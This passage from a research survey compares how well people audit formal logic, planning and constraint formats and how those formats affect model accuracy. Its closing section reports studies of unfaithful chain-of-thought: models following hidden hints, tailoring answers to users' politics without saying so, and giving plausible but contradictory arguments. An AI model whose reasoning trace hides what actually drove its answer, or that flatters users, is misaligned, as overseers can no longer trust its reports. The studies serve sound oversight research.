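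Temporal logic adds operators for time to ordinary logic, such as `G` for "at every step" and `F` for "at some step". In signal temporal logic (STL), the operators also have time limits. For example, `G[0,30](distance_to_red > 1) and F[0,30](at_goal)` means that a robot stays more than one square away from every red player for 30 steps and reaches the goal at some point in those steps.

### Judging a robot's rules

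Siu and colleagues asked 62 adults 30 questions about a game of capture the flag on a grid. Each question showed a starting position and a set of rules for the blue team, written in signal temporal logic (STL). Participants had to decide whether blue would win with every plan that obeyed the rules, whether some plan could obey the rules and still lose, or whether no plan could obey them. They learned the notation and practised with feedback beforehand, and they earned money for each correct answer.

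On average, participants answered 45 percent correctly. Random guessing would give about 33 percent, but half of the rule sets in the pool were valid, so a participant who approved every set without reading it would have scored about 50 percent.

Participants tended to approve the rules they were shown. They were right more often than not about valid rules, but they usually failed to notice when rules allowed a loss. An auditor with this habit would raise few false alarms and catch few errors. Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants stopped once they had found one winning plan. Suppose the only rule is `F[0,30](at_goal)`. An auditor may approve it after thinking of a plan that wins by going straight to the goal. But the rule doesn't keep the robot away from the red players, so it also permits a plan that runs into one.

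Participants who were more familiar with formal methods, the use of mathematical logic to specify and check systems, tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak (0.28). The 13 participants whom the researchers counted as familiar were very confident whether they were right or wrong, so an expert's confidence would not help anyone decide which verdicts on these rules to recheck. By contrast, the code readers in Basili and Selby's experiment had a good sense of how much they had missed.

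### Drawing plans before deciding

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) ran a follow-up, also called *STL*, to see whether people do better when they have to work through examples. Their 55 participants each judged ten sets of rules for a robot that had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming next to a red player. This time they could answer only "valid" or "invalid".

Two of the three groups had to draw plans on the map before answering. They had to draw three plans that obeyed the rules and won to call the rules valid, or one that obeyed them and lost to call the rules invalid. For one of these groups, software rejected any plan that broke the rules.

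| Group | Correct verdicts | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew plans, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew plans, software checked them | 67% | 40 minutes |

Drawing plans roughly doubled the time people spent, but the differences in accuracy were not significant. Overall accuracy was 65 percent, excluding eight people who gave up.

That is a smaller improvement on 45 percent than it looks, because the later experiment offered two options instead of three, which makes guessing easier. If we crudely assume that people either know an answer or guess at random, participants knew about 18 percent of the answers in the earlier experiment and about 30 percent in the later one. The later rules were also longer, with 43 to 97 symbols compared with 17 to 49.

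The drawings suggest why the exercise had so little effect. When the rules were invalid, people who wrongly approved them were more likely to have drawn plans that obeyed them than people who correctly rejected them. Those who approved the rules had understood them well enough to follow them, and were satisfied after finding three ways to win. One participant took a better approach and imagined that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. An auditor has a chance of finding the flaw only by looking for a way to lose.

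People also had trouble following the rules, and 34 percent of the plans they drew without feedback broke them. But Hurley and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between valid and invalid rules, so the strong tendency to approve in the earlier experiment may have depended on its design.

### Replacing the symbols with English

Siu and colleagues tested whether difficulty with the symbols explained these scores. They presented the rules as raw formulas, as decision trees, and as English with each condition on its own line and indentation to show the grouping, much as Logical English does. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the three formats, although participants preferred the English and several said it was closer to natural language.

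The experiment doesn't rule out a modest benefit from English, but if the symbols had been the main obstacle, replacing them with English should have made a visible difference. Its English was a literal translation of each symbol, and a freely written explanation might work better. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), models link each part of a requirement to a part of the formula so that people without training can compare them.

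*Reasoning about formal software specifications* (Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot, 1996) found that many of the mistakes people make with logic in everyday language also appear when they reason about specifications in Z, a software specification notation based on set theory and logic. According to Siu and colleagues, this line of research found that trained readers treated a rule as relevant to a case because the two shared the same terms, even when the rule didn't apply, and that they reasoned less strictly when a specification referred to things in the real world. An auditor reading a predicate called `sealed` might therefore rely on what usually happens to sealed records instead of on what the rule permits. Hurley and colleagues left English out of their experiment because of such findings.

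English has done better in simpler tasks. Tobias Kuhn, who helped develop Attempto Controlled English, showed people without training in logic a small diagram of a situation and had them judge statements about it as true or false. They understood the statements better and faster in controlled English than in a simplified version of a formal notation for knowledge bases. The statements were short, though, and each concerned only the situation in the diagram.

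A well-designed interface can also make temporal logic usable. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), people with no training in logic used such an interface to ask about the behaviour of a simulated driver. They did very well at interpreting temporal-logic queries and at choosing the right query for a question. Most of their mistakes came from confusing being behind another car with having one behind them, or from ignoring the constraints on what the driver did in between. Ignoring a constraint is the more worrying mistake for an auditor, because the missing condition about the seal in the record-release program is also a constraint.

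### What trained readers get wrong

The best scores for reading a formal notation come from students who were learning it. *Formal Specification Comprehension* (Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer, 2014) tested 25 students during the last third of a course on the formal notation Z. Each question gave a short specification and some input, and the students chose the results that followed, with no time limit.

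| What the question tested | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Mathematical symbols | 89% |
| "If A then B" | 83% |
| The same statement as "not A, or B" | 82.5% |
| An "if" inside another "if" | 66% |
| An operation that didn't cover every situation | 63% |

These students could read Z. They had the most trouble with nested conditions and with gaps. Both matter in the hospital example, where the PDDL error about record 17 depends on which bracket contains the seal, and the logic program leaves the seal out of one rule.

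Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a simpler relative of STL without numerical time limits. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studies how people misunderstand it. The research began after a speaker introducing LTL at a research talk made a mistake and nobody in the audience noticed. Over two years, Greenman and colleagues collected answers from students on a logic course and from 29 researchers who had already used LTL. Participants translated formulas into English, translated English into formulas, and decided whether a sequence of events satisfied a formula.

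All three tasks produced errors, among researchers as well as students. Some errors came from operators with familiar names. The formula `sealed U court_order` reads as "sealed until court order". In everyday English, that can be true of a record that stays sealed forever, but in LTL the formula also requires a court order to arrive eventually. An auditor who reads `U` as an ordinary "until" would approve a formula that requires more than the hospital's policy does.

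People made the most errors when translating English into LTL and did fairly well when translating LTL into English. This is encouraging for a system in which a model writes the formulas and a person reads them, but that person also has to decide whether the formula is the right one. Siu and colleagues' reanalysis of the answers about sequences of events showed that people were right more often than not and did worst on sequences that violated the formula.

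### Rules that help people and rules that get in the way

Another group of researchers measures comprehension of a logic program by how accurately people classify new cases after briefly studying it. The programs come from inductive logic programming, in which software learns rules from examples. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, credit Stephen Muggleton and colleagues with first showing, in 2018, that learned rules can raise this accuracy. On a simple classification task, people who had studied the rules did better on new cases than people who had studied only examples.

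Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, asked when such rules stop helping. They measured the effect of an explanation as the accuracy of people who received it along with examples, minus the accuracy of people who learned from examples alone. A positive result means the explanation helped, and a negative one means it did harm.

The researchers disguised noughts and crosses so that people couldn't rely on their experience of the game. Their software learned a logic program with rules for winning in one, two or three moves. Under the rule for winning in two moves, the player makes a move that leaves them with two pairs and the opponent with none. A pair is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. The opponent can block only one of the two pairs. Participants saw such rules as sentences and pictures rather than code.

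In the main trial, Ai and colleagues compared 58 people with middling scores at the start, half of whom received explanations. The explanations made no difference in positions winnable in one move and improved play in positions winnable in two (p = 0.028). In positions that took three moves, people who received explanations got worse (p = 0.005).

Ai and colleagues explain this pattern with a "cognitive window". They predict that a rule will do harm if it is too complex for people to learn, and that it will not help if applying it takes at least as much effort as solving the problem with only basic knowledge. They estimate effort by counting 1 for each variable, 1 for each character in a constant, and 1 for each statement plus the total for everything inside it. A noughts-and-crosses board counts as 10, with 1 for the board and 1 for each square. The effort of applying a rule is the total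 for every statement a solver evaluates on the way to the answer. Finding one legal move counts as 34, with 12 for the query, 21 for the same statement with the new board filled in, and 1 for the result "true".

On this measure, the two-move rule saves effort because counting pairs is less work than going through the opponent's possible replies. The one-move rule saves none because it is just an instruction to make the winning move. The three-move rule takes seven clauses when written out in full, and participants' descriptions of their strategies suggested that they could manage between two and four. A condition such as `authorised(R)` in the hospital's program might save an auditor effort in the same way as counting pairs, since it gathers the grounds for release under one name.

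There is little evidence for the window. The support for each of its predictions comes from one rule in one game, and the limit on complexity came from the same experiment it was meant to explain. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses showed no consistent effect. Participants also studied only correct rules and then tried to play well. This did not test whether they would notice a faulty rule, since people can apply a faulty rule perfectly.

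The order in which people see the rules also matters. In the 2022 study, people with no programming background did better when they learned to merge two sorted lists before learning to sort one. An auditor of a longer logic program might do better by starting with the helper rules and working up to the rules that use them.

In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025), people learned to choose the most informative test for finding a fault in an electrical circuit, then applied the same strategy to water pipes and to searching a list. Of the 144 people in the analysis, 40 received no explanations, 62 received explanations that language models had written from learned logic programs, and 42 received short explanations written by experts. The planned comparison showed no significant difference between the groups in any of the three settings.

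A later, exploratory analysis covered the 56 people who had done well on their first question. In the circuit task, those given the experts' explanations clearly outperformed both other groups, while those given the models' explanations did no better than those given none. The experts' explanations were brief and gave the main rule for making the decision, whereas the models' were longer and more structured. Language models acting as judges had rated the models' explanations above the hand-written templates from earlier studies, so a developer who chose a translator by such ratings could end up with explanations that don't help people.

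### Checking plans and planning files

People have checked plans made by models in English more often than in PDDL. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 30 participants accepted or rejected plans for a robot with two grippers that moves balls between rooms. Each participant judged two plans from a conventional planner and two from GPT-4o, a language model from 2024.

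| Plans | Share that were right | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional planner | 100% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 76% |
| GPT-4o with an explanation | 50% | 88% |
| GPT-4o with a chance to revise | 50% | 69% |

People wrongly rejected 12 percent of the conventional planner's plans, all of which were correct. Their higher score on these plans doesn't show that the plans were easier to check, because anyone who accepted every plan would have scored 100 percent. If people wrongly rejected GPT-4o's correct plans at the same rate, they caught about 64 percent of its faulty ones. That estimate is rough, since people could have been more suspicious of a planner that had already made a mistake.

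The improvement with explanations was statistically significant, but the explanations told people, before they decided, whether the plan was correct and, if it wasn't, what was wrong with it. People still reached the wrong verdict 12 percent of the time. Participants who could have GPT-4o rewrite part of a plan appeared to trust it more and judge it less accurately, though neither change was significant. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may have assumed a revised plan must be better.

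*MyPDDL* (Strobel and Kirsch, 2020), which describes a set of editing tools, includes the closest test of people reading PDDL itself. Eight people who had used a programming language with similar brackets, but had never seen PDDL, watched a 30-minute tutorial and then had six minutes to find 17 planted errors in a 54-line domain file. They found an average of 7.6 errors (45 percent) in plain text and 10.3 (61 percent) when colours marked the parts of the file that were valid PDDL.

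Highlighting is easy to add and seems worth having, although one participant did worse with it. But most of the planted errors were slips that software can find without a person, such as missing brackets, misspelled keywords and mismatched variable names. These results don't show whether a reader would notice that `pick-up` lacks the precondition `(hand-empty)`, and no published experiment appears to test this.

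Some developers don't show users the PDDL. *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (2023) describes two ways to do this. Software can translate the domain file into English for the user to review, or the user can suggest a plan, which a validator replays to find the first action whose preconditions aren't met. The second method finds preconditions that are too strict. A user who suggested the workable eight-step plan for fetching insulin and dressings would not discover the missing `(hand-empty)`, because the faulty domain accepts that plan too. To discover it, the user would have to suggest a plan that should fail, such as one with two pick-ups in a row, and see the validator accept it.

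### One case or every case

The tasks in these experiments differ in how much a person has to consider. To decide whether one plan obeys a set of rules, a person compares that plan with each rule. To approve the rules, a person has to establish something about all plans:

> For every plan *p*, if *p* obeys the rules, then *p* wins.

A robot that can stay still or move in four directions has 5³⁰ possible paths over 30 steps, or about 9 × 10²⁰. Finding one losing path that obeys the rules is enough to reject them, but there are too many paths for a person to approve the rules by checking winning ones.

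The type of task could explain most of the difference between the favourable and unfavourable results. Kuhn's participants, the students of Z, and the people who played noughts and crosses all applied a statement or rule to one situation at a time, while the participants with the lowest scores had to judge everything the rules permitted. The studies also differ in notation, training and number of answer options, so the comparison is only suggestive. A cleaner test would give the same people both tasks with the same rules.

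If the explanation is right, software should search for the cases and people should judge them. Hurley and colleagues propose showing people unusual plans that only just satisfy the rules, since errors are most likely to appear there. Siu and colleagues suggest showing example plans beside the rules, and asking people which of several rule sets is valid so that they can't simply approve the one in front of them. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), a person labels example sequences as acceptable or unacceptable and answers questions in English. The software works out the formula from these responses, so the person never has to judge one. Its developers have not yet tested it with human users.

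For the hospital's rule, a solver can already list every combination in which the faulty program releases a sealed record, because someone has specified that releasing one is wrong. Winning was just as easy to define in the grid games, so software could have checked the rules without participants. People are needed when nobody can define the bad outcome in advance. The software must then select which permitted cases to show them, with no information about which ones they would object to.

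## What each format costs the model in accuracy

An auditor gains little from a readable format if the model makes more mistakes when writing in it. A format can cause mistakes because it can't express the problem, or because the model isn't fluent enough in it to state the problem correctly. These mistakes are separate from the legibility tax, which is the accuracy lost by training a model to write prose that is easy to check.

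### What a format cannot state

Suppose a note says that record 19 isn't sealed and that the hospital has either the patient's consent or a court order, without specifying which. Either one is enough, so the hospital may release the record. First-order logic can express the note directly.

```
Consent(r19) | CourtOrder(r19).
-Sealed(r19).
```

A prover can derive `Release(r19)` from these two lines and the release rule. The first line can't be written as a Prolog fact, because a Prolog fact can state only one thing. It can be written in answer-set programming, where rules, as Beiser and Penz define them, allow several alternatives to the left of `:-`. The solver would return one answer set with consent and another with a court order, and the hospital may release the record in both.

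*Intermediate Languages Matter* (Beiser, Penz and Musliu, 2025) tested several formal languages but left logic programming out of its tests on FOLIO, the logic questions written by experts, because those questions need ideas from classical logic that standard logic programs can't, for practical purposes, encode. The backwards inference about Karen and *Black Mirror* is one example.

PDDL also cannot express some constraints, such as a numerical one in a block-stacking puzzle mentioned in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026). Before writing the file, the model had to work out which true-or-false facts would have the same effect. An auditor who reads only the file sees those facts but not the constraint they represent.

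Python doesn't help when a question isn't a calculation, even though it can express anything a computer can calculate. In *Do Large Language Models Excel in Complex Logical Reasoning with Formal Language?*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested models on 66 sets of reasoning tasks, with the reasoning in four formats: prose, Python, code for a constraint solver, and code for Z3, a solver that looks for values satisfying a list of logical and arithmetic conditions. GPT-4o did best in prose at understanding humour and recognising styles of language; in Python at matching brackets, sorting words and tracking objects that change places; and with Z3 on tasks with strict logical rules. The constraint solver gave the best results on law school admission test questions, which consist largely of constraints.

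Overall, most models did best in prose, and their scores fell most in the formal languages on the hardest tasks. The exception was QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length, which did well in all four formats. GPT-4o also did best in prose on school mathematics, although Gao and colleagues had found a clear advantage for Python there three years earlier.

### A program that fails and a program that is wrong

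Beiser and colleagues measure fluency with two numbers. The execution rate is the share of questions for which the model writes something the solver can run. Execution accuracy is the share of those runs that give the right answer. Overall accuracy is the product of the two.

Suppose a model translates 600 questions, the solver can run 480 of the translations, and 360 of those give the right answer. The execution rate is 80 percent, execution accuracy is 75 percent, and overall accuracy is 0.80 × 0.75, or 60 percent. In 120 of the 240 failures, the solver reports an error, so it is clear that there is no answer. In the other 120, it returns a wrong answer with nothing to distinguish it from a right one.

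Another format could also reach 60 percent overall accuracy if it ran every time and gave 240 wrong answers. It would leave the auditor twice as many wrong answers to catch as the first format. Execution accuracy can also overstate how well a model translates, because a faulty translation can give the right answer by luck when there are only two or three possible answers.

### Four logical languages and seven models

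Beiser and colleagues compared answer-set programming, the Python-based rule language Pyke, and two notations for first-order logic. One notation used the standard symbols, and the other used a form the Python library NLTK can read. Both notations were run through the same prover. Each model saw one sample translation and could not correct its errors. The table gives average accuracy on ProofWriter and ProntoQA, a similar set of questions about fictional creatures.

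| Model | Pyke | Answer-set programming | First-order logic, NLTK form | First-order logic, standard symbols | Prose (best score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 20.8% | 6.8% | 54.9% | 52.0% | 68.8% |
| Ministral-8B | 39.9% | 35.0% | 75.2% | 75.9% | 86.6% |
| DeepSeek-8B | 1.4% | 24.0% | 15.8% | 33.2% | 87.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.8% | 61.0% | 72.7% | 72.9% | 84.0% |
| DeepSeek-32B | 53.4% | 63.7% | 59.4% | 61.1% | 99.2% |
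| DeepSeek-V3 | 68.2% | 78.3% | 84.1% | 76.5% | 99.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.3% | 88.8% | 80.3% | 85.5% | 99.0% |
| All seven, as reported | 45.8% | 53.9% | 60.4% | 65.3% | |

(The rows for individual models average 51 percent for answer-set programming and 63 percent for the NLTK form. The paper seems to have mixed up some results between these two, but the order of the four languages stays the same.)

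The overall ranking doesn't reliably predict how the formats rank for any one model. Answer-set programming was the best formal language for DeepSeek-R1 and the worst for Llama-8B. Many of the differences within a row are also no larger than the uncertainty in the averages.

The table exaggerates the lead of prose, because the last column gives each model's best score and the others give averages over two datasets and eight prompt layouts. When only best scores are compared, DeepSeek-V3 reached 99.8 percent in prose and 100 percent in first-order logic, and GPT-4o-mini reached 84 and 100 percent. First-order logic was tested in more settings, though, so it had more chances of a high score by luck. The strongest models therefore had almost nothing to gain from a solver on these questions, while a small model could gain a lot with a suitable prompt. Beiser and Penz had earlier found that changing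 the language and the help in the prompt could shift accuracy by up to 53 points.

Each language also had its own typical errors. Models left out line breaks in Pyke and gave the same predicate different numbers of arguments in first-order logic. In answer-set programming, they confused the two kinds of negation and wrote things like `-not p1(wren)`, which the solver rejects. If a model instead writes `not` where it needs the minus sign, as in the penicillin example, the program still runs and only a reader can catch the error.

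### Familiar and unfamiliar code

Scheduling is a harder test, because the solver has to search through many possible answers. *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on three kinds of scheduling problem and a set of logic puzzles. The models either answered directly or wrote a program in plain Python or for Z3. According to the abstract, writing a program did worse than answering directly in 15 of the 24 combinations of model and problem set, though the counts in the text add up to 16. Python did better than Z3 in 15 of the 24, even though Z3 does the searching and a Python program has to include its own.

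The researchers examined 80 programs that ran without error but returned no plan or a wrong one. Most had a wrong constraint, often because the model had miscopied a value. In one program, a time window ended at 16 instead of 18. An auditor has to compare the program with the question to find such an error, as with the wrong values in Chen and colleagues' financial programs.

Newer models write Python well. In the 2026 study by Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, three models each wrote Python for 100 calendar problems, and 93 to 98 percent of the programs were correct. One of the models, Qwen3.8-27B, had much more trouble with Z3 and often called Z3 functions that don't exist.

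| Qwen3.8-27B writing for Z3 | Programs with an output | Correct programs | Correct share of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar scheduling | 87 of 100 | 85 | 98% |
| Logic puzzles | 62 of 100 | 59 | 95% |
| Meeting planning | 29 of 100 | 27 | 93% |

With Python, Qwen scored 97 percent on the calendar problems and 95 percent on the puzzles. Its scores with Z3 were 12 and 36 points lower. Almost all of the drop came from Z3 programs that produced no answer. When a Z3 program produced an answer, it was nearly always right.

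*Formalize, Don't Optimize* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with stronger models. The test set had 4,577 problems of 100 kinds, such as scheduling and packing. Models wrote plain Python, Python that calls a solver, or MiniZinc, a language for stating constraints. The MiniZinc programs used the same solver as the Python programs that called one, so comparing those two formats isolates the effect of the language.

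| Model and format | Right answer | Wrong answer | No usable answer in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, plain Python | 63.4% | 14.7% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, Python with solver | 70.2% | 8.4% | 21.4% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, MiniZinc | 52.2% | 4.3% | 43.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, plain Python | 60.6% | 10.2% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Python with solver | 71.6% | 10.0% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, MiniZinc | 54.4% | 4.4% | 41.2% |

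MiniZinc has the lowest overall accuracy but also the fewest wrong answers, which are the ones an auditor has to catch. This may be partly because MiniZinc programs produce answers mainly for the easier cases. Wrong answers here also include workable solutions that aren't the best when the problem requires the best one.

Asking DeepSeek-V3.2, the weakest model, to make its solver programs efficient lowered its share of correct answers from 43.9 to 36.5 percent. Models sometimes added unverified constraints that ruled out the right solution. An auditor would also have to check these constraints, with nothing in the question to compare them with.

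### Writing PDDL

PDDL shows the opposite pattern, in which files run but describe the wrong problem. Vyas and colleagues had 20 models from 2023 and 2024 write planning problems from English descriptions, with no example to copy. Most could write valid syntax, but the best model matched the correct version for only about 32 percent of the problems. GPT-4o-mini wrote valid syntax most often but was among the worst at matching the correct version, so a model's ability to write files that run is weak evidence that the files are correct.

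The models were even worse at writing the plans themselves. Given correct files, the best model wrote a valid plan 16.9 percent of the time, compared with 86.3 percent for a conventional planner.

Results from 2026 are better but still include many wrong plans. In the study by Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 76 of 100 block-stacking problems correctly. Nearly all of its files ran, so about a quarter of the problems ended in a plan that looked usable but was wrong. This happened even though the prompt supplied a correct problem file and the model mainly had to write the actions and the extra constraints.

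Descriptive names help both the model and the auditor. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, replaced the predicate names in a block-stacking domain with unfamiliar ones and changed nothing else. The share of a model's plans that were valid fell from 67.5 to 40 percent. The renaming would not have affected a symbolic planner.

### Where the solver still has an advantage

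In 2023, a solver improved GPT-4's accuracy on ProofWriter by 12 points in Pan and colleagues' system and 26 in LINC. Newer models showed almost no such gain in *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models* (Wang, Seggoju and Paschke, 2026), which tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a DeepSeek reasoning model on three sets of logic questions. Each model answered once in prose and once by writing formulas for a solver. Averaged over the three sets, accuracy differed between the two methods by less than one percentage point for every model, and prose was slightly ahead for two of them.

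The effect of format on accuracy varies more among smaller models. GPT-5-nano scored 98.8 percent on ProofWriter in prose but 45 percent when it had to write formulas. The 45 percent includes some lucky guesses, because the system picked an answer at random whenever the formulas didn't run. Qwen3-32B did better with a solver than in prose on all three sets.

The questions in ProofWriter need at most five steps. Wang, Seggoju and Paschke generated new ones that needed up to 17.

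| Reasoning steps needed | Prose | Formulas and solver |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| 3–5 | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| 6–9 | 78.7% | 84.0% |
| 10–13 | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| 14–17 | 59.3% | 73.7% |

The solver makes no mistakes in derivations of any length, but its score still falls on longer problems because they contain more sentences to translate. On the longest questions, both methods answered "uncertain" too often. Prose reasoning identified 94 percent of the uncertain statements but only 43 percent of the true ones and 29 percent of the false. The researchers warn that the solver's lead is probably an upper limit because they built the questions from logical formulas.

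A model can also write formulas and then work out the answer itself. *Know Your Limits* (2026) tested this on legal questions and found that it gave several models their highest accuracy. Formal notation may help a model organise its reasoning. But the models' conclusions did not always match what the solver derived from the same formulas, so an auditor can't treat a conclusion as proved unless a solver has derived it.

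### Whether imposed formats harm reasoning

A related dispute concerns formats such as JSON, XML and YAML, which software uses to exchange data. A developer might require a model to put its reasoning in one labelled field and its answer in another. In *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), Tam and colleagues found that models reasoned worse under such requirements, and worse still under stricter ones. But the scores varied widely. On one task, the same model averaged 25 percent in JSON, 22 percent in XML and 67 percent in YAML, although the three formats can hold the same content.

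Requiring a format might lower accuracy because the request itself distracts the model, or because of constrained decoding, in which software blocks every word that would break the format's grammar. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separated these causes by giving models the same request with and without the blocking. The difference in accuracy was small, so most of the loss came from the request. Letting the model reason freely and format the result afterwards recovered most of the lost accuracy.

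The loss also depends on the model. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites the same researchers' finding that most closed-weight models, which companies offer only as a service, lose little or nothing. It also cites a causal analysis that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios, which suggests that some earlier studies measured something else. But it reports that in a study by Ray (2026), strict enforcement made every output valid and lowered accuracy by up to 8.7 points.

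Much of the disagreement may be about whether the format lets the model reason before it answers. *The Format Tax* recounts a proof by Banerjee and colleagues (2025) that a model restricted to a finite set of outputs, with no reasoning first, can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. These are the problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve however long the input is. Adding a required field for reasoning to the format removes that limit.

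When a model writes logical formulas, constrained decoding can improve accuracy by preventing malformed output, as it did in work cited by *The Format Tax*. Constrained decoding could in principle have stopped Qwen from calling functions that Z3 doesn't have, but it could not have corrected a time window that ended at 16 instead of 18.

### What machine-checked proofs add

Lean is a language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check every step. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof system solved three problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad by writing proofs in Lean.

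AI systems can therefore write difficult formal texts correctly, at least when a checker rejects every invalid step and they can keep trying until it accepts the result. Their success with a checker doesn't show how often a model gets a formal text right on the first attempt. When a model formalizes a hospital's rule, no checker can test whether the formal version matches what the hospital meant. Readers of a Lean proof also have to confirm for themselves that the theorem is the intended one.

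### When a small loss matters

Whether legibility can be the deciding factor in choosing a format depends on how many wrong answers auditors miss. If a model is wrong in a share *e* of cases and auditors catch a share *d* of those errors, the share of all cases with an undetected error is *e*(1 − *d*).

A given loss in accuracy becomes harder to justify as models improve. Suppose a model is right 98 percent of the time in prose and auditors catch 70 percent of its errors. Then 0.6 percent of its answers are wrong and undetected. If another format lowers accuracy to 97 percent, the model makes 50 percent more errors, and auditors would have to catch 80 percent of its errors to keep the undetected share at 0.6 percent. For a model that is right only 60 percent of the time, a detection rate of about 71 percent would make up for losing one point of accuracy.

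On short deductive questions, strong models now do about equally well in prose and in logic, so it is reasonable to choose whichever is easier to read. But on a set of ordering puzzles, GPT-5 made no errors in prose and was wrong 0.4 percent of the time with a solver, and better auditing can't make up for errors that prose would have avoided. On long derivations, formal logic may be both more accurate than prose and shorter to read. Models are now accurate enough in plain Python for simple scheduling, but in PDDL they still produce too many plausible but wrong plans to justify choosing it for readability alone.

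With MiniZinc, GPT-5.3-Codex gave 18 fewer right answers per 100 cases than with Python and the same solver, but also half as many wrong ones. This tradeoff is worthwhile if someone can handle the unanswered cases another way, but not if leaving a case unanswered does as much harm as answering it wrongly.

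## Whether the readable version produced the answer and fits the question

An auditor can check every line of a trace, find no errors, and still be mistaken about what the model did. The model may have reached its answer for reasons that the trace leaves out. Or it may have written a program that correctly solves a different question from the one asked. Neither problem necessarily appears as a bad step, so a more legible format may not expose it.

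### Reasons that the trace leaves out

Researchers often test for unfaithful reasoning by planting a hint in the question, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. If the model switches to B and its trace never mentions the expert, the trace omits something that affected the answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reports such an experiment, in which models often followed the hint without mentioning it.

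Models also do this without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and separately "Is Y bigger than X?" Some models consistently answered yes to both or no to both, and gave a plausible argument each time. The cause seems to have been a bias towards yes or no, which neither argument mentioned. The rate was as high as 13 percent for one model but only 0.37 percent for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. The low rates are encouraging, but they cover only one kind of contradiction. A trace can also be incomplete without giving a false reason. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes such cases, where nobody could have predicted from the reasoning what the model did.

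Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested whether models disclose that they tailored an answer to the user's preferences. They wrote 100 scenarios, including a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Each prompt also contained evidence of the user's preference, such as liberal or conservative politics. The evidence was either a plain summary of the preference or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer it. This evidence appeared either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, like a search of the user's inbox.

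Fifteen open-weight models answered 5,000 such prompts and, for comparison, 100 prompts with no preference. A language model read each trace without the answer and judged whether the trace included an explicit decision to tailor the answer. It then read each answer without the trace and judged whether the answer took the preferred side. The researchers counted only cases where the same model had taken no firm position when the prompt included no preference.

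If a share *c* of answers match the preference, and the decision to tailor appears in the trace for a share *v* of those, then *c*(1 − *v*) of all answers match the preference without the decision appearing in the trace. If *c* is 50 percent and *v* is 60 percent, that share is 20 percent. In the experiment, *c* was between 43 and 58 percent, depending on where and how the preference appeared. For all 15 models, the decision appeared in the trace less often when the preference came from a tool, and less often when the model had to infer it. The share of answers that matched without the decision in the trace was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tool results than for user messages.

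These figures probably overstate how often the traces omitted something that influenced the answer. The prompts covered both sides of each issue equally, so a model that ignored the preference and picked a side would still match it about half of the time. In those cases, the trace would be accurate without mentioning the preference. Excluding cases where the model already had a firm position reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If models ignored tool results more often than user messages, that could explain part of the gap between the two.

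Gema and colleagues also had another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, look for tailored answers. When it could read the trace, it rated a randomly chosen answer that followed the preference above one that didn't 71 to 73 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. Without the trace, its score was only one or two points lower when the preference was in the user's message, and not detectably different when the preference came from a tool. Instructing models to say where each piece of information came from did not reliably narrow the gap between tool results and user messages. The gap narrowed for seven models and widened for four, and for some of the seven it narrowed because the models became less open about preferences in user messages.

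Suppose an assistant working on record 17 finds an email from a manager who is tired of delays, and its trace cites the patient's consent but not the email. An auditor can still catch the error, because the argument conflicts with the hospital's rule. The omission matters more for a question such as what a patient would reasonably expect, because there might be sound arguments both for and against release, and the assistant might have chosen between them because of the email.

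Even in a trace that leaves nothing out, it can be hard to tell which steps mattered. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) stopped small Qwen models after each step and had them finish the problem 50 times from there. They counted a step as important if it changed how often the model reached its original answer. In one geometry problem, the model twice wondered, in similar words, whether it had made a mistake. The first time made no difference, but the second time it found a sign error, and its chance of reaching the final answer rose from about 52 to 94 percent. Language models that tried to pick out the important steps by reading the trace did better than a simple baseline but well short of what was possible. After special training, they did fairly well on traces that ended in a wrong answer, which auditors most need to understand, but remained poor on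 the others.

### Making the program produce the answer

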